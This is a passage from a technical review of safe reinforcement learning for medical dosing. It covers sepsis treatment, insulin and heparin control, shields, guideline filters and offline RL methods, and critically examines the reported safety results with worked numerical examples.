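Wang, Kawano and colleagues, in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, added such a constraint in June 2026. The controller maximises the expected reward over a treatment period of length $T$:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \int_{t_k}^{t_{k+1}} r(x_t, u_t)\, dt\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the patient's condition, $u_t$ is the treatment and $N$ is the number of interactions. It must also satisfy three conditions:

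$$N \le K, \qquad t_{\min} \le \delta_k \le t_{\max}, \qquad \Pr\{g(x_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \in [0,T]\} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The first constraint is a hard cap on the number of interactions, and the second sets the shortest and longest allowed interval $\delta_k$. In the third, $g$ is zero or negative when the patient is safe. For a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L, $g$ is the lactate level minus 8.5. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, so it is a common measure of severity in sepsis.

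The safety condition applies to the whole course of treatment. A patient whose lactate level is 7 at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. but reaches 9 in the afternoon counts as unsafe, even though the patient would pass a check at both of those times. The parameter $\alpha$ is the largest share of patients who may exceed the limit at any point, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ at least 95 percent have to stay safe throughout. Unlike the lactate limit, the cap on interactions holds for every patient.

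In the sepsis experiment, treatment lasted 96 hours and intervals could range from half an hour to 36 hours. As with the eye patient who had three visits left, the controller must reject intervals so short that the remaining interactions couldn't cover the rest of the treatment period.

### A margin that grows with the interval

The controller can check lactate only at an interaction, so Wang and colleagues require the patient to be some distance below the limit at that point. The distance must cover the largest rise that could plausibly occur before the next interaction:

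$$m(\delta) = L\left(\frac{e^{|\lambda|\delta} - 1}{|\lambda|}\,v + \eta\, e^{|\lambda|\delta}\, \overline{W}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the patient's drift at the start of the interval, and $\lambda$ is how fast a deviation grows relative to its size. $\overline{W}$ is an upper bound on the accumulated random disturbances, such as a new complication, and $\eta$ is how strongly the patient responds to them. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that $g$ can change when the patient's condition changes by one unit. The controller may choose an interval $\delta$ only if $g(x_k) + m(\delta) \le 0$.

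Suppose $L$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.1 per hour, $v$ is 0.2 mmol/L per hour and there are no disturbances. The margin is then $2(e^{0.1\delta} - 1)$:

| Time to next interaction | Margin (mmol/L) | Highest lactate level at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.21 | 8.29 |
| 4 hours | 0.98 | 7.52 |
| 8 hours | 2.45 | 6.05 |
| 12 hours | 4.64 | 3.86 |
| 16 hours | 7.91 | 0.59 |
| 24 hours | 20.05 | None |

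Tripling the interval from 4 to 12 hours makes the margin almost five times as large, because the rise compounds. Fewer interactions therefore require wider margins, and if the cap on interactions is low enough, the safety condition cannot be met. At a lactate level of 2, the upper end of the normal range, the longest permitted interval is about 14.5 hours. Covering 96 hours would take at least seven interactions, even if treatment brought lactate back to 2 every time. With a lactate limit of 4 instead of 8.5, it would take at least 14.

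The two requirements can also conflict during treatment. If a patient has a lactate level of 7.5 with 36 hours and two interactions left, the margin allows an interval of about four hours. The last interaction would then have to cover 32 hours, which the margin rules out at any lactate level. Wang and colleagues recommend a separate emergency procedure for patients whose condition leaves the normal operating range. Such a procedure would probably need interactions outside the cap.

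Random disturbances make the margin wider still. The theorem divides the total risk allowance $\alpha$ among the interactions:

1. At each interaction, the chance that the patient fails the margin check may be at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The chance that disturbances before the next interaction exceed the assumed bound $\overline{W}$ is also at most $\varepsilon$.
3. If neither happens, the patient stays safe for the whole interval. The chance of an unsafe interval is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.
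4. With at most $K$ intervals, the chance of any unsafe interval is at most $2K\varepsilon$. Choosing $\varepsilon \le \alpha/(2K)$ keeps this below $\alpha$.

For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 8$, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.0031, or about one in 320. The margin this requires depends on what the designer knows about the disturbances. If the designer knows only their average squared size, the bound $\overline{W}$ has to be about 18 times their typical (root-mean-square) size. If extreme disturbances are as rare as under a normal distribution, a bound of the mean plus 3.4 standard deviations is enough.

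A higher cap leaves a smaller risk allowance for each interval, which slightly increases the margin. In the example, shorter intervals have a much stronger effect, so more interactions still make safety easier to achieve.

The formula can be far too cautious for a patient who is recovering. A negative $\lambda$ means that deviations shrink on their own, but the formula uses the absolute value of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = -0.1$, the drift in the example could raise lactate by at most 1.4 mmol/L in 12 hours, yet the formula still requires a margin of 4.6 mmol/L. This caution doesn't endanger the patient directly, but it uses up interactions.

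In practice, nobody knows $\lambda$ for a particular patient, so Wang and colleagues propose estimating the margin from records of how far patients' conditions moved over intervals of different lengths. The theorem needs the largest change within the interval, but their estimate compares only the start and end, so it would miss a rise that had already reversed. They acknowledge that this is an approximation.

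For the experiment, Wang and colleagues simplified the margin further to a constant, such as 5.0 or 5.7 mmol/L, because a margin that depended on the interval made training unstable. With the numbers in the table, these two margins would cover intervals of 12.5 and 13.5 hours, but the controller could choose intervals of up to 36 hours. They also trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits an average cost. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the safety of the controllers they tested.

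### The sepsis experiment

The test patient was a simulator built from the intensive-care record of one representative patient. It combined simple physiological equations with a neural network that corrected them, and tracked six measurements, including lactate, oxygen levels and urine output. At each interaction, the controller set the oxygen supply, the intravenous fluid rate, the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and the time until the next interaction. The reward was based on the SOFA score, with a penalty for using vasopressors.

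Wang and colleagues trained four methods, both with learned timing and with equal spacing. CPO and a variant called PCPO had a lactate constraint, while SAC and TRPO did not. They ran each trained controller 100 times under each of five random seeds, with more noise than in training. The results for $K = 8$ are below. A run counts as safe if lactate stayed under 8.5 mmol/L from hour 20 to hour 96. The last column shows how often the controller increased treatment when oxygen saturation or urine output was too low.

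| Method | Timing | Safe runs | SOFA score | Average lactate (mmol/L) | Increased treatment when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Learned | 100% | 7.85 | 6.23 | 87.6% |
| CPO | Equal | 0.6% | 8.15 | 8.53 | 53.4% |
| PCPO | Learned | 99.6% | 7.92 | 5.83 | 16.0% |
| PCPO | Equal | 4.6% | 8.06 | 7.85 | 7.4% |
| SAC | Learned | 25.8% | 8.92 | 6.60 | 1.2% |
| SAC | Equal | 0% | 8.25 | 8.24 | 47.5% |
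| TRPO | Learned | 3.2% | 8.59 | 9.75 | 71.6% |
| TRPO | Equal | 0.2% | 8.08 | 8.54 | 24.9% |

Only the combination of learned timing and constrained training kept nearly all runs safe. Learned timing without a constraint made SOFA scores worse than equal spacing did, so choosing the interval freely can be harmful if training doesn't limit the danger. Of the two safe controllers, CPO increased treatment in 87.6 percent of the situations that called for it and PCPO in only 16 percent, which suggests that staying within the lactate limit is not enough to judge the quality of care.

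The 100 percent figure leaves out the first 20 hours, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. In a matching test with $K = 12$, both versions of CPO lowered average lactate to below the limit, which implies that the average started above the limit. If so, no controller could have met the original condition of staying safe throughout.

Wang and colleagues trained one controller per method and used the five seeds only to vary the test conditions, so the results don't show whether a second training run would do as well. The outcome also depended on the cost limit, which controls how strictly training enforces the constraint. In a separate test with $K = 10$, CPO with learned timing was almost perfectly safe at some cost limits between 2.8 and 3.3 but clearly less safe at others.

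The simulator may reward questionable treatment. In its physiological equations, vasopressors only raise lactate and reduce urine output, and the six measurements don't include blood pressure, which these drugs are given to raise. The neural network could add some benefit, but the reward also penalises vasopressors. Both CPO controllers in the $K = 12$ test gave almost no vasopressors, which a real patient with dangerously low blood pressure might not survive.

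Wang and colleagues point out that the lactate limit is loose, since doctors consider levels above 2 mmol/L abnormal and levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality. For CPO, the gain in SOFA score from learned timing was a modest 0.30 points, on a scale where one organ system can contribute up to 4.

A further test used only PCPO and TRPO, on models built from groups of similar patients. All the controllers, including those with equal spacing, stayed below the original limit of 8.5 mmol/L, so learned timing no longer had a large safety advantage. Wang and colleagues then lowered the limit to 3.5 mmol/L to show differences between the methods, and PCPO with learned timing still had high safety rates.

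Equal spacing is also easy to beat when a patient starts out very ill. With eight interactions over 96 hours, it allows only two treatment decisions, at hours 0 and 12, before the safety count begins at hour 20. A fixed schedule with more interactions on the first day might have done nearly as well as learned timing, but the experiment didn't include one. In MedGym, a larger test with simulated patients, learned timing did not reliably improve safety.

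## Keeping the patient's condition within safe bounds

A controller can obey every limit on doses and treatments and still harm the patient. In the diabetes test of MINT, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty stayed within its limit of 40 treatments a day, but average glucose rose to about 300 mg/dL. In intensive care, a permitted dose can push blood pressure too high or thin the blood enough to cause bleeding. Keeping the patient's condition within safe bounds therefore requires separate safeguards. The table lists the main ones, roughly from weakest to strongest.

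| Safeguard | What happens to a dangerous dose | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | The controller learns that it scores badly, but may still give it | The penalty is the right size |
| Constraint during training | It becomes rare on average | The patient responds like the training patients |
| Rule-based filter | A written rule blocks or replaces it | The rule suits this patient |
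| Predictive shield | A forecast of its effects blocks it | Forecast errors stay within a known margin |
| Control with an updated patient model | The planner avoids it if a plausible version of the patient would come to harm | The real patient resembles one of those versions |

### Penalties and constraints in training

GLUCOSE, the insulin controller in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, earns 0.2 points when glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL. The score falls on either side of that range, reaching −1 below 70 and at 220 or above. A second penalty grows with the square of the dose, so doubling the dose quadruples the penalty. Because the glucose score never drops below −1, a reading of 35, which can kill, scores the same as a reading of 65 or 230, and the immediate reward does not favor the milder problem.

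Negative rewards can also make an emergency score better than continued treatment, as Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) point out in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*. Suppose a controller loses 0.1 points per step for imperfect glucose, and an emergency ends the episode with a penalty of 15 points. With 200 steps left and no discounting, continuing at that rate loses 20 points, so the controller scores better by letting the patient collapse. Zhao and colleagues kept all rewards between 0 and 1, so each further step of treatment can add to the score but never reduce it. They also added a module that adjusts the chosen dose according to current glucose and its trend. In simulation, median time in range was 87.45 percent, with no severe hypoglycaemia. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose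 Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, object that this kind of module only reacts to the current reading and can't prevent hypoglycaemia.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, presented July 2026) compares two kinds of training constraint. One controller had average limits, enforced with Lagrangian multipliers. Glucose could be below 90 mg/dL at most 5 percent of the time and above 140 mg/dL at most 20 percent. A third limit discouraged more than 6 units of insulin on board by day or 3 at night.

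The other controller had a *barrier* condition, which applies at every step:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad h(s) = G - 90$$

Here $h$ is the distance between glucose $G$ and the lower bound of 90, and $\eta$ is the largest fraction of that distance that glucose may fall by in one step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and glucose at 110, the distance is 20, so glucose must be at least 108 a minute later. From 95, it may fall only to 94.5, so it can approach 90 but never cross it. A matching condition keeps glucose below 140.

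In practice, training only penalises predicted breaches of these conditions, and the predictions come from a simple linear patient model. The conditions also cover only the next minute, when a new dose has hardly begun to act, so they can't by themselves rule out a dose that causes low blood glucose two hours later.

The first test covered one virtual adult for three days, with meals of random sizes at random times. The comparison included TD3, an actor-critic method without safety constraints, and the Yale protocol, a set of hospital rules for intravenous insulin.

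| Controller | 70–180 mg/dL | Below 70 | Below 90 | Above 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale protocol | 74.5% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 57.4% |
| TD3, unconstrained | 88.9% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 37.9% |
| Average limits | 89.2% | 0% | 4.3% | 45.0% |
| Barrier condition | 89.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 45.2% |

In the first patient, both constrained controllers avoided hypoglycaemia without reducing time in range. But with the controller that used average limits, glucose was above 140 mg/dL for 45 percent of the time, more than twice what its constraint allowed. Across ten virtual adults, glucose was also below 90 for 7.5 percent of the time with this controller, over its limit of 5 percent. The figure was 3.6 percent with the barrier controller, with little variation between patients, and 15.6 percent with TD3. Baldisseri and colleagues did not report time below 70 for the whole group, so it is unclear whether the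 constrained controllers avoided hypoglycaemia in every patient.

Constraints learned on one patient may not hold for another. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight constrained methods on single virtual patients and tested them on nine others for each type of diabetes. Time in range fell from 87.3 to 76.7 percent with Constrained Policy Optimization, and from 85.3 to 75.2 percent with PPO with a Lagrangian penalty. Five other methods lost between 8 and 13 percentage points, and the remaining method did badly on all patients. Training on one patient makes this an especially hard test, and more varied training would probably narrow the gap. It couldn't remove the problem, though, because the constraint would still describe patients the controller has already treated.

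### Filters built from guidelines

A rule-based filter checks each proposed dose just before the patient receives it. For sepsis, the rules usually come from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international set of treatment guidelines. Typical rules forbid high-dose vasopressors before the patient has had enough fluid, or aggressive fluids once the patient is stable. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) instead infers constraints from clinicians' records.

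Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined a filter with constrained training. They used four rules from the 2021 guidelines and trained with five random seeds. Constrained training alone had a violation rate of 22.88 percent, the lowest of the methods they compared. Adding the filter cut this to 0.41 percent and changed about 21 percent of the policy's decisions.

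The constrained policy's survival rate of 78.4 percent is much less impressive. Zhang and Mi used ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built from about 17,000 patient records. In it, 78 percent of patients survive when treatments are chosen at random, 78 percent under the estimated policy of real clinicians, and 88 percent under the best possible policy.

Random treatment does so well because the benchmark effectively allows only treatments that clinicians gave fairly often to patients in a similar condition. If a controller picks anything else, the simulator substitutes the average effect of the allowed treatments, so a reckless dose does no more harm than an average allowed one. The experiment shows that a filter can enforce guidelines, but not whether enforcing them saves lives. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from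 the benchmark.

Clinicians break such rules too. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that they violated its version of the sepsis rules at a rate of 7.9 percent in intensive-care records. The rate was 13.1 to 18.2 percent for policies trained without constraints and 5.3 to 7.8 percent for those trained with them. Some of the clinicians' violations were probably mistakes, but others may have been deliberate, for example when a patient with a failing heart couldn't tolerate more fluid. A strict filter would block both, so clinicians need a way to override it.

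A policy can also pass every check on its doses but choose them for bad reasons. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a policy with a shield on the same benchmark and reached the best possible survival. Gross then calculated exact outcome probabilities under the policy and measured how much it depended on each input. The policy relied mostly on the patient's previous doses and much less on the patient's condition, so it might fail with patients whose condition changes in ways the earlier doses don't reflect.

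### Predicting the effect of a dose

A predictive shield simulates what would happen after each candidate dose. The one in Kwon and colleagues' study takes the insulin doses the policy is most likely to choose and forecasts glucose after each. If the lowest predicted value is under 80 mg/dL, the shield makes the dose much less likely. The 10-point margin above the clinical limit of 70 allows for forecast errors, much like the lactate margin in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*. Suppose the forecast is never more than $\varepsilon = 10$ mg/dL too high. Then any dose that passes satisfies

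$$G_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ G_{\text{predicted}} - \varepsilon \ \ge\ 80 - 10 = 70$$

If the forecast stays within this error with probability 99 percent, the guarantee holds with the same probability for each dose that passes the check. There are 288 decisions a day, so adding up their 1 percent risks gives no useful bound for the whole day. The shield's penalties are also finite, so the controller can still choose a dose that failed the check. Kwon and colleagues switch the forecast off when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise made the shield overreact there. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrate.

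Even so, the shield helped most controllers. On virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, it raised time in range by 8.1 percentage points for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and by 4.7 for Constrained Policy Optimization. Both gained about 14 points on virtual patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump. Two weaker controllers gained nothing in type 1 diabetes. The shield chooses among doses the policy already favours, so it can't do much if all of them are poor.

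The length of a shield's forecast also matters. In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) forecast glucose only 30 minutes ahead. If a dose fails the safety check, their program gives the largest smaller dose it can find that passes, or no dose if it finds none. Virtual adults spent 83.75 percent of the time in range and 8.83 percent, or about two hours a day, below 70. With a standard PID controller, they spent 21.76 percent of the time below 70. But mealtime insulin such as Humalog has its strongest effect more than two hours after injection, so a 30-minute forecast misses most of a dose's effect.

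### A patient twice as sensitive as the model assumes

Suppose glucose is 130 mg/dL and the controller proposes 1 unit of insulin. The shield uses a model in which a unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, so it predicts a low point of 90 and allows the dose. But this patient is twice as sensitive to insulin, perhaps after exercise, so the dose lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL, to 50.

| | Model | Patient |
|---|---|---|
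| Fall in glucose from 1 unit | 40 mg/dL | 80 mg/dL |
| Lowest glucose | 90 mg/dL | 50 mg/dL |
| Above the shield's floor of 80? | Yes | No |

The shield worked as designed, but its forecast was 40 mg/dL too high and its margin was only 10 mg/dL. When a patient is twice as sensitive to insulin as the model assumes, the error equals the whole predicted fall, so the margin covers only doses that the model expects to lower glucose by 10 mg/dL or less. At a glucose of 150 mg/dL, the shield would approve up to 1.75 units, which by simple arithmetic would lower the patient's glucose to 10 mg/dL. The body would resist such a fall, but the patient would still be in serious danger.

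Later readings would reveal the mistake only slowly. In the first half hour, glucose might fall by 10 instead of 5, a difference that sensor noise could hide. By the time the shield blocks further insulin, the first dose has already been injected and can't be removed.

A safer shield would test each dose on several versions of the patient. If it required glucose to stay at or above 80 at both sensitivities, it would allow up to 0.625 units at a glucose of 130. That dose would lower glucose to 80 in the sensitive patient and to 105 in the ordinary patient. But the tighter limit would slow the treatment of high glucose for everyone with normal sensitivity.

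### Learning the patient's response from measurements

Dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is an early example of this approach. Too little heparin leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause bleeding. Clinicians can't measure its concentration directly, so every four to six hours they adjust the dose using aPTT, a test of how long blood takes to clot. The usual target is 1.5 to 2.5 times the patient's normal value. Heparin's half-life ranges from 30 minutes to 2.5 hours, so after four hours one patient may have 0.4 percent of a dose left and another 33 percent.

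He and Mintz (2023), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing*, dealt with this uncertainty in four steps:

1. A pharmacokinetic model links the doses to the hidden heparin level, and the heparin level to the clotting test.
2. After each test, the program estimates both the current level and how quickly this patient clears the drug.
3. It generates several plausible versions of the patient and weights each by how well it fits the tests so far.
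4. It plans a series of doses that keeps clotting in the target range across these versions, and repeats the process after the next test.

In a simulation with 25 patients, this method kept clotting in range 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for a standard protocol based on body weight. He and Mintz proved that the doses approach the best possible ones as test results accumulate. This guarantee helps little with the first dose, when the program has the least data about the patient.

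Later glucose controllers also updated a patient model, but used neural networks instead of pharmacokinetic equations. Kwon and colleagues' forecaster combines a set of learned glucose curves and recalculates their weights for each patient from recent data. Huang and colleagues trained a network on readings collected while the controller was treating the virtual patient. Their program discards any plan that would take glucose below 54 mg/dL, a low limit with no margin for error. It kept virtual adults' glucose in range 72.51 percent of the time, 2.54 percentage points more than the baseline. Neural networks can fit more complicated responses, but clinicians can't inspect them as easily as the equations for heparin.

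In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) proved that their insulin controller keeps glucose within set bounds for every patient whose parameters lie in known ranges. The controller doesn't need a model fitted to each patient. The proof assumes that meals raise glucose no faster than a stated maximum, that the pump can deliver enough insulin to counter them, and that the estimates of glucose and insulin stay within three standard deviations of the true values. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one estimate in 370 will fall outside that range.

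At the lower bound, insulin already in the body must also lower glucose more slowly than the body's own regulation raises it. For a patient whose usual glucose is 120 mg/dL and whose lower bound is 70, regulation raises glucose by 1.4 mg/dL a minute at that bound, with the model's average parameters. A pump can't take insulin back, so the controller can meet this condition only by having given less earlier.

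### When no dose is allowed

Masking falls back on doing nothing, but for a person with type 1 diabetes, going without insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. According to Huang and colleagues, its effects include vomiting and coma, and it can be fatal.

Suppose a patient may inject four times a day and has used all four injections when dinner raises their glucose to 280 mg/dL. A fifth dose would be medically safe, so the daily limit is the only reason they can't take it.

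A shield may be right to reject every dose of insulin. If glucose is 250 but active insulin will bring it down to 75 within two hours, more insulin would do harm, and the patient should wait and perhaps eat later. After a large meal, however, glucose may rise above 180 whatever the controller does, because insulin acts too slowly. A shield that checks both an upper and a lower limit, as Kwon and colleagues' does, could then reject every option, including no insulin. If it penalizes every option equally, the penalties cancel out and the policy chooses as if there were no shield.

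Liu and colleagues skip the forecast when glucose is high and rising. This avoids leaving the patient untreated, but it removes that check just when the controller is likely to choose a large dose, although fixed caps on insulin on board still apply. Huang and colleagues hand control to a separate safety controller if every option looks unsafe. This seems better, provided someone has tested that controller in exactly these situations.

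The simplest way to avoid running out of doses is to reserve some for emergencies. Suppose a patient has four occasions a day on which an extra dose might become necessary, each with an independent probability of 10 percent. One reserved dose would be too few on 5.2 percent of days, or about 19 days a year. Two would be too few on about one day a year. The reserve must be added to the routine injections, because a person who needs four a day has none to spare. It goes unused on most days. It runs out sooner on bad days, such as during an illness, when the needs for extra doses aren't independent.

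Another remedy is to allow an extra rescue dose, as with eye injections, for example once glucose has been above 250 for two hours. But if training doesn't penalize rescue doses, a controller can learn to let glucose rise to 250 to get one. Training should therefore penalize a rescue dose more than a routine one, and testers should count the two separately. The paracetamol limit allows no such exception, so a patient who has reached it and is still in pain needs a different drug.

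An early warning can prevent some of these emergencies. Before each injection, the program could simulate the rest of the day with the doses that would remain. If two remaining injections would keep glucose below 250 but one wouldn't, the program would alert the patient before giving the second-last injection. The warning relies on the same patient model as the shield, so it can fail for the same reasons. A cautious setting will also produce false alarms that people learn to ignore.

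The last resort is to hand the decision to a clinician. The system still needs a default action while the patient waits. For a pump user with high glucose, this should usually be a background insulin rate agreed in advance, because stopping insulin would make things worse. Calls to clinicians could also be frequent. ICU-Sepsis uses four-hour steps, or six decisions a day, and Zhang and Mi's filter changed 21 percent of them. If each change required a call, a unit with 20 such patients would get about 25 calls a day. These calls need an allowance outside any cap on interactions, as does the emergency procedure for sepsis.

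## Learning from past records and judging by them

Offline reinforcement learning can use stored treatment records twice, first to train a controller and then to estimate how well it would have performed. The same gaps in the records affect both steps, so an evaluation can repeat a mistake from training instead of exposing it.

### What the records leave out

*Confounding* occurs when the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth in severe and mild cases alike, and doctors give it mainly to severe cases:

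| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All patients | 336 of 1,000 (33.6%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

A controller whose state includes severity can compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. Without severity in its state, the controller would estimate that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death, and would withhold the drug. Real records contain some of what doctors know about severity, such as lactate levels, but they seldom describe how ill the patient looked.

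Records also contain little about treatments that clinicians avoid. If a clinic injects every eye patient monthly, its records hold no evidence on what happens after eight weeks without an injection.

Outcomes can also be missing, and not at random, because clinicians order more tests when they are worried. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a recorded action may be an order rather than a delivered treatment. A controller that counted orders could reach a patient's treatment limit by including doses the patient never received.

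### Conservative Q-learning

Each update in ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the doses available in the next state. If a dose never appears in the records, the neural network extrapolates its value. Some of these estimates are too high, and taking the highest favours them. A program training in a simulator would soon try the dose and correct the error, but one learning only from records can't, so the error spreads back to the estimates for earlier decisions.

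*Conservative Q-learning* lowers the estimates for doses that are rare in the records. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to set anaesthetic doses in *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*. The program minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

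The squared term is the usual Q-learning error, where $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the other term, $\mu$ stands for the candidate doses and $D$ for the doses in the records. The loss rises with the estimated values of candidate doses and falls with those of recorded doses. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this term counts.

For a table of estimates, setting the derivative to zero gives the effect of one such update exactly:

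$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often clinicians chose dose $a$ in state $s$. Suppose they choose between a usual dose and a higher one, the program considers both equally, and $\alpha$ is 1:

| How often clinicians gave the higher dose | Change in its estimate | Change in the usual dose's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
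| 10% | −4 | +0.44 |
| 1% | −49 | +0.49 |

If clinicians never gave the higher dose, no recorded outcome holds its estimate up, and the penalty keeps pushing it down.

The penalty depends on how rare a dose is in the records, not how harmful it is. It lowers the value of a large dose that was right for a few unusual patients but doesn't lower the value of a harmful dose that everyone gives. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* therefore treats this kind of conservatism as evidence about a method's statistical behaviour, not as proof of clinical safety.

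### Keeping the patient's condition within the records

A controller that chooses only common doses can still bring the patient into an uncommon condition. For example, a litre of fluid may be an ordinary choice for someone with sepsis and low blood pressure, but a controller that gives a litre six times in a day could bring the patient into a state that the records barely cover, where its estimates would again be guesses.

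Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) address this in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*. Their method, OGSRL, restricts states as well as actions:

1. A classifier called the guardian learns which combinations of patient state and treatment the records cover. In theory, it draws the tightest boundary that leaves out only a small share of the recorded combinations.
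2. The program builds a patient model that predicts the next state from the most similar recorded cases.
3. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trains a policy in this model. One constraint caps how often the policy strays outside the guardian's boundary. Two more cap safety costs, for oxygen saturation below 92 percent and urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

All three constraints limit averages. The guardian works only during training, so unlike a shield, it doesn't check recommendations at the bedside. A patient who resembles no one in the records would still get a recommendation.

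Yan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a policy that meets the guardian's constraint will probably stay within the covered region for a set number of steps. The proof applies to a boundary made from polynomials, but the experiment used a simpler approximation based on similar cases.

OGSRL was tested on 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. The controller set intravenous fluids and vasopressors every four hours for up to 72 hours, and its reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score.

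| Method | Agreement with clinicians | Increased treatment when needed | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' treatment | – | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 13.0% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 30.5% | 5.53% |
| CPO in the patient model, no guardian | Under 0.01% | 49.6% | No estimate |
| OGSRL (the same, with guardian) | 54.9% | 44.8% | 1.38% |

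Without the guardian, CPO's policy almost never agreed with clinicians, and its score for abrupt changes in fluids was about 76 times theirs. Adding the guardian made that score nearly identical to the clinicians'. OGSRL reduced the share of states with low urine output more than any other method, and had the second-largest reduction for low oxygen.

The mortality figures are much weaker evidence, because no patient received the treatment. A drop from 6.32 to 1.38 percent would prevent 78 percent of deaths. In ICU-Sepsis, the simulated benchmark from the previous section, the best possible policy prevents only about 45 percent. The two settings aren't identical, but a gain this large is more likely to come from errors in the estimate than from a treatment that intensive-care doctors have overlooked.

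### Inferring limits from what clinicians do

Yan and colleagues chose their safety limits from medical guidelines. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* presents the Constraint Transformer, which is designed to learn the limits from sepsis records instead. The work was motivated by the doses recommended by a controller trained with DDPG, an actor-critic method. The controller recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min in 7.4 percent of decisions, compared with 2.3 percent for physicians. It also changed the dose by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in 21 percent of decisions, compared with 2.5 percent for physicians.

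The method has four steps:

1. A model learns to imitate clinicians' treatment and to predict how the patient's condition will change.
2. The program asks this model for treatment sequences with an unrealistically high reward and labels them as violations. The assumption is that chasing so high a reward leads to breaking limits that clinicians respect.
3. A transformer, a neural network that can weigh every step of a sequence, learns to assign a high cost to these sequences and a low cost to the clinicians' own.
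4. A constrained learning method trains a policy with an average cap on that cost.

Because the cost depends on whole sequences, it can reflect sudden jumps in dose as well as high doses. The learned cost rose with patients' mortality, and the resulting policy never gave a dose above 0.75 or made a jump of that size.

However, the highest dose the policy recommended was 0.11 µg/kg/min, near the bottom of the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2. The paper criticises a hand-written cost for producing a policy that avoided high doses by giving no vasopressor at all, but a policy with a maximum of 0.11 is not much better. Physicians sometimes exceeded 0.75, presumably for patients in severe shock, and it would have given those patients less than a sixth as much.

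Such caution probably raises the score on one of the paper's measures of success. Equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died are ranked by how closely the policy's dose matches the doctor's, and the score is the percentage of survivors in the closer half. Chance would give 50 percent. The policy scored 60.0 percent for fluids and vasopressors combined, compared with 58.9 percent for the same learning method without the inferred cost. But patients on low doses are usually less ill, so a policy that gave everyone a low dose would match the doctors best on patients who were likely to survive anyway.

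A more basic problem is that limits learned this way reflect clinicians' habits, which are not always based on safety. Clinicians may avoid a treatment because it is dangerous, but also because it is expensive, unfamiliar or unavailable at night. If a clinic has appointments only once a month, the minimum interval between eye injections inferred from its records would be a month, whatever the eye needs. A harmful practice that most clinicians share would appear safe. The inferred cost may help flag unusual treatments, but someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which of them to forbid.

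### What "zero violations" means

Yuan and colleagues studied anaesthesia in burn patients aged 65 or over, using 614 episodes from two intensive-care databases. Propofol keeps the patient unconscious but lowers blood pressure, and a low dose of ketamine can reduce the amount of propofol needed. Their controller adjusted both drugs and had a safety violation rate of 0.0 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for a version without its safeguard.

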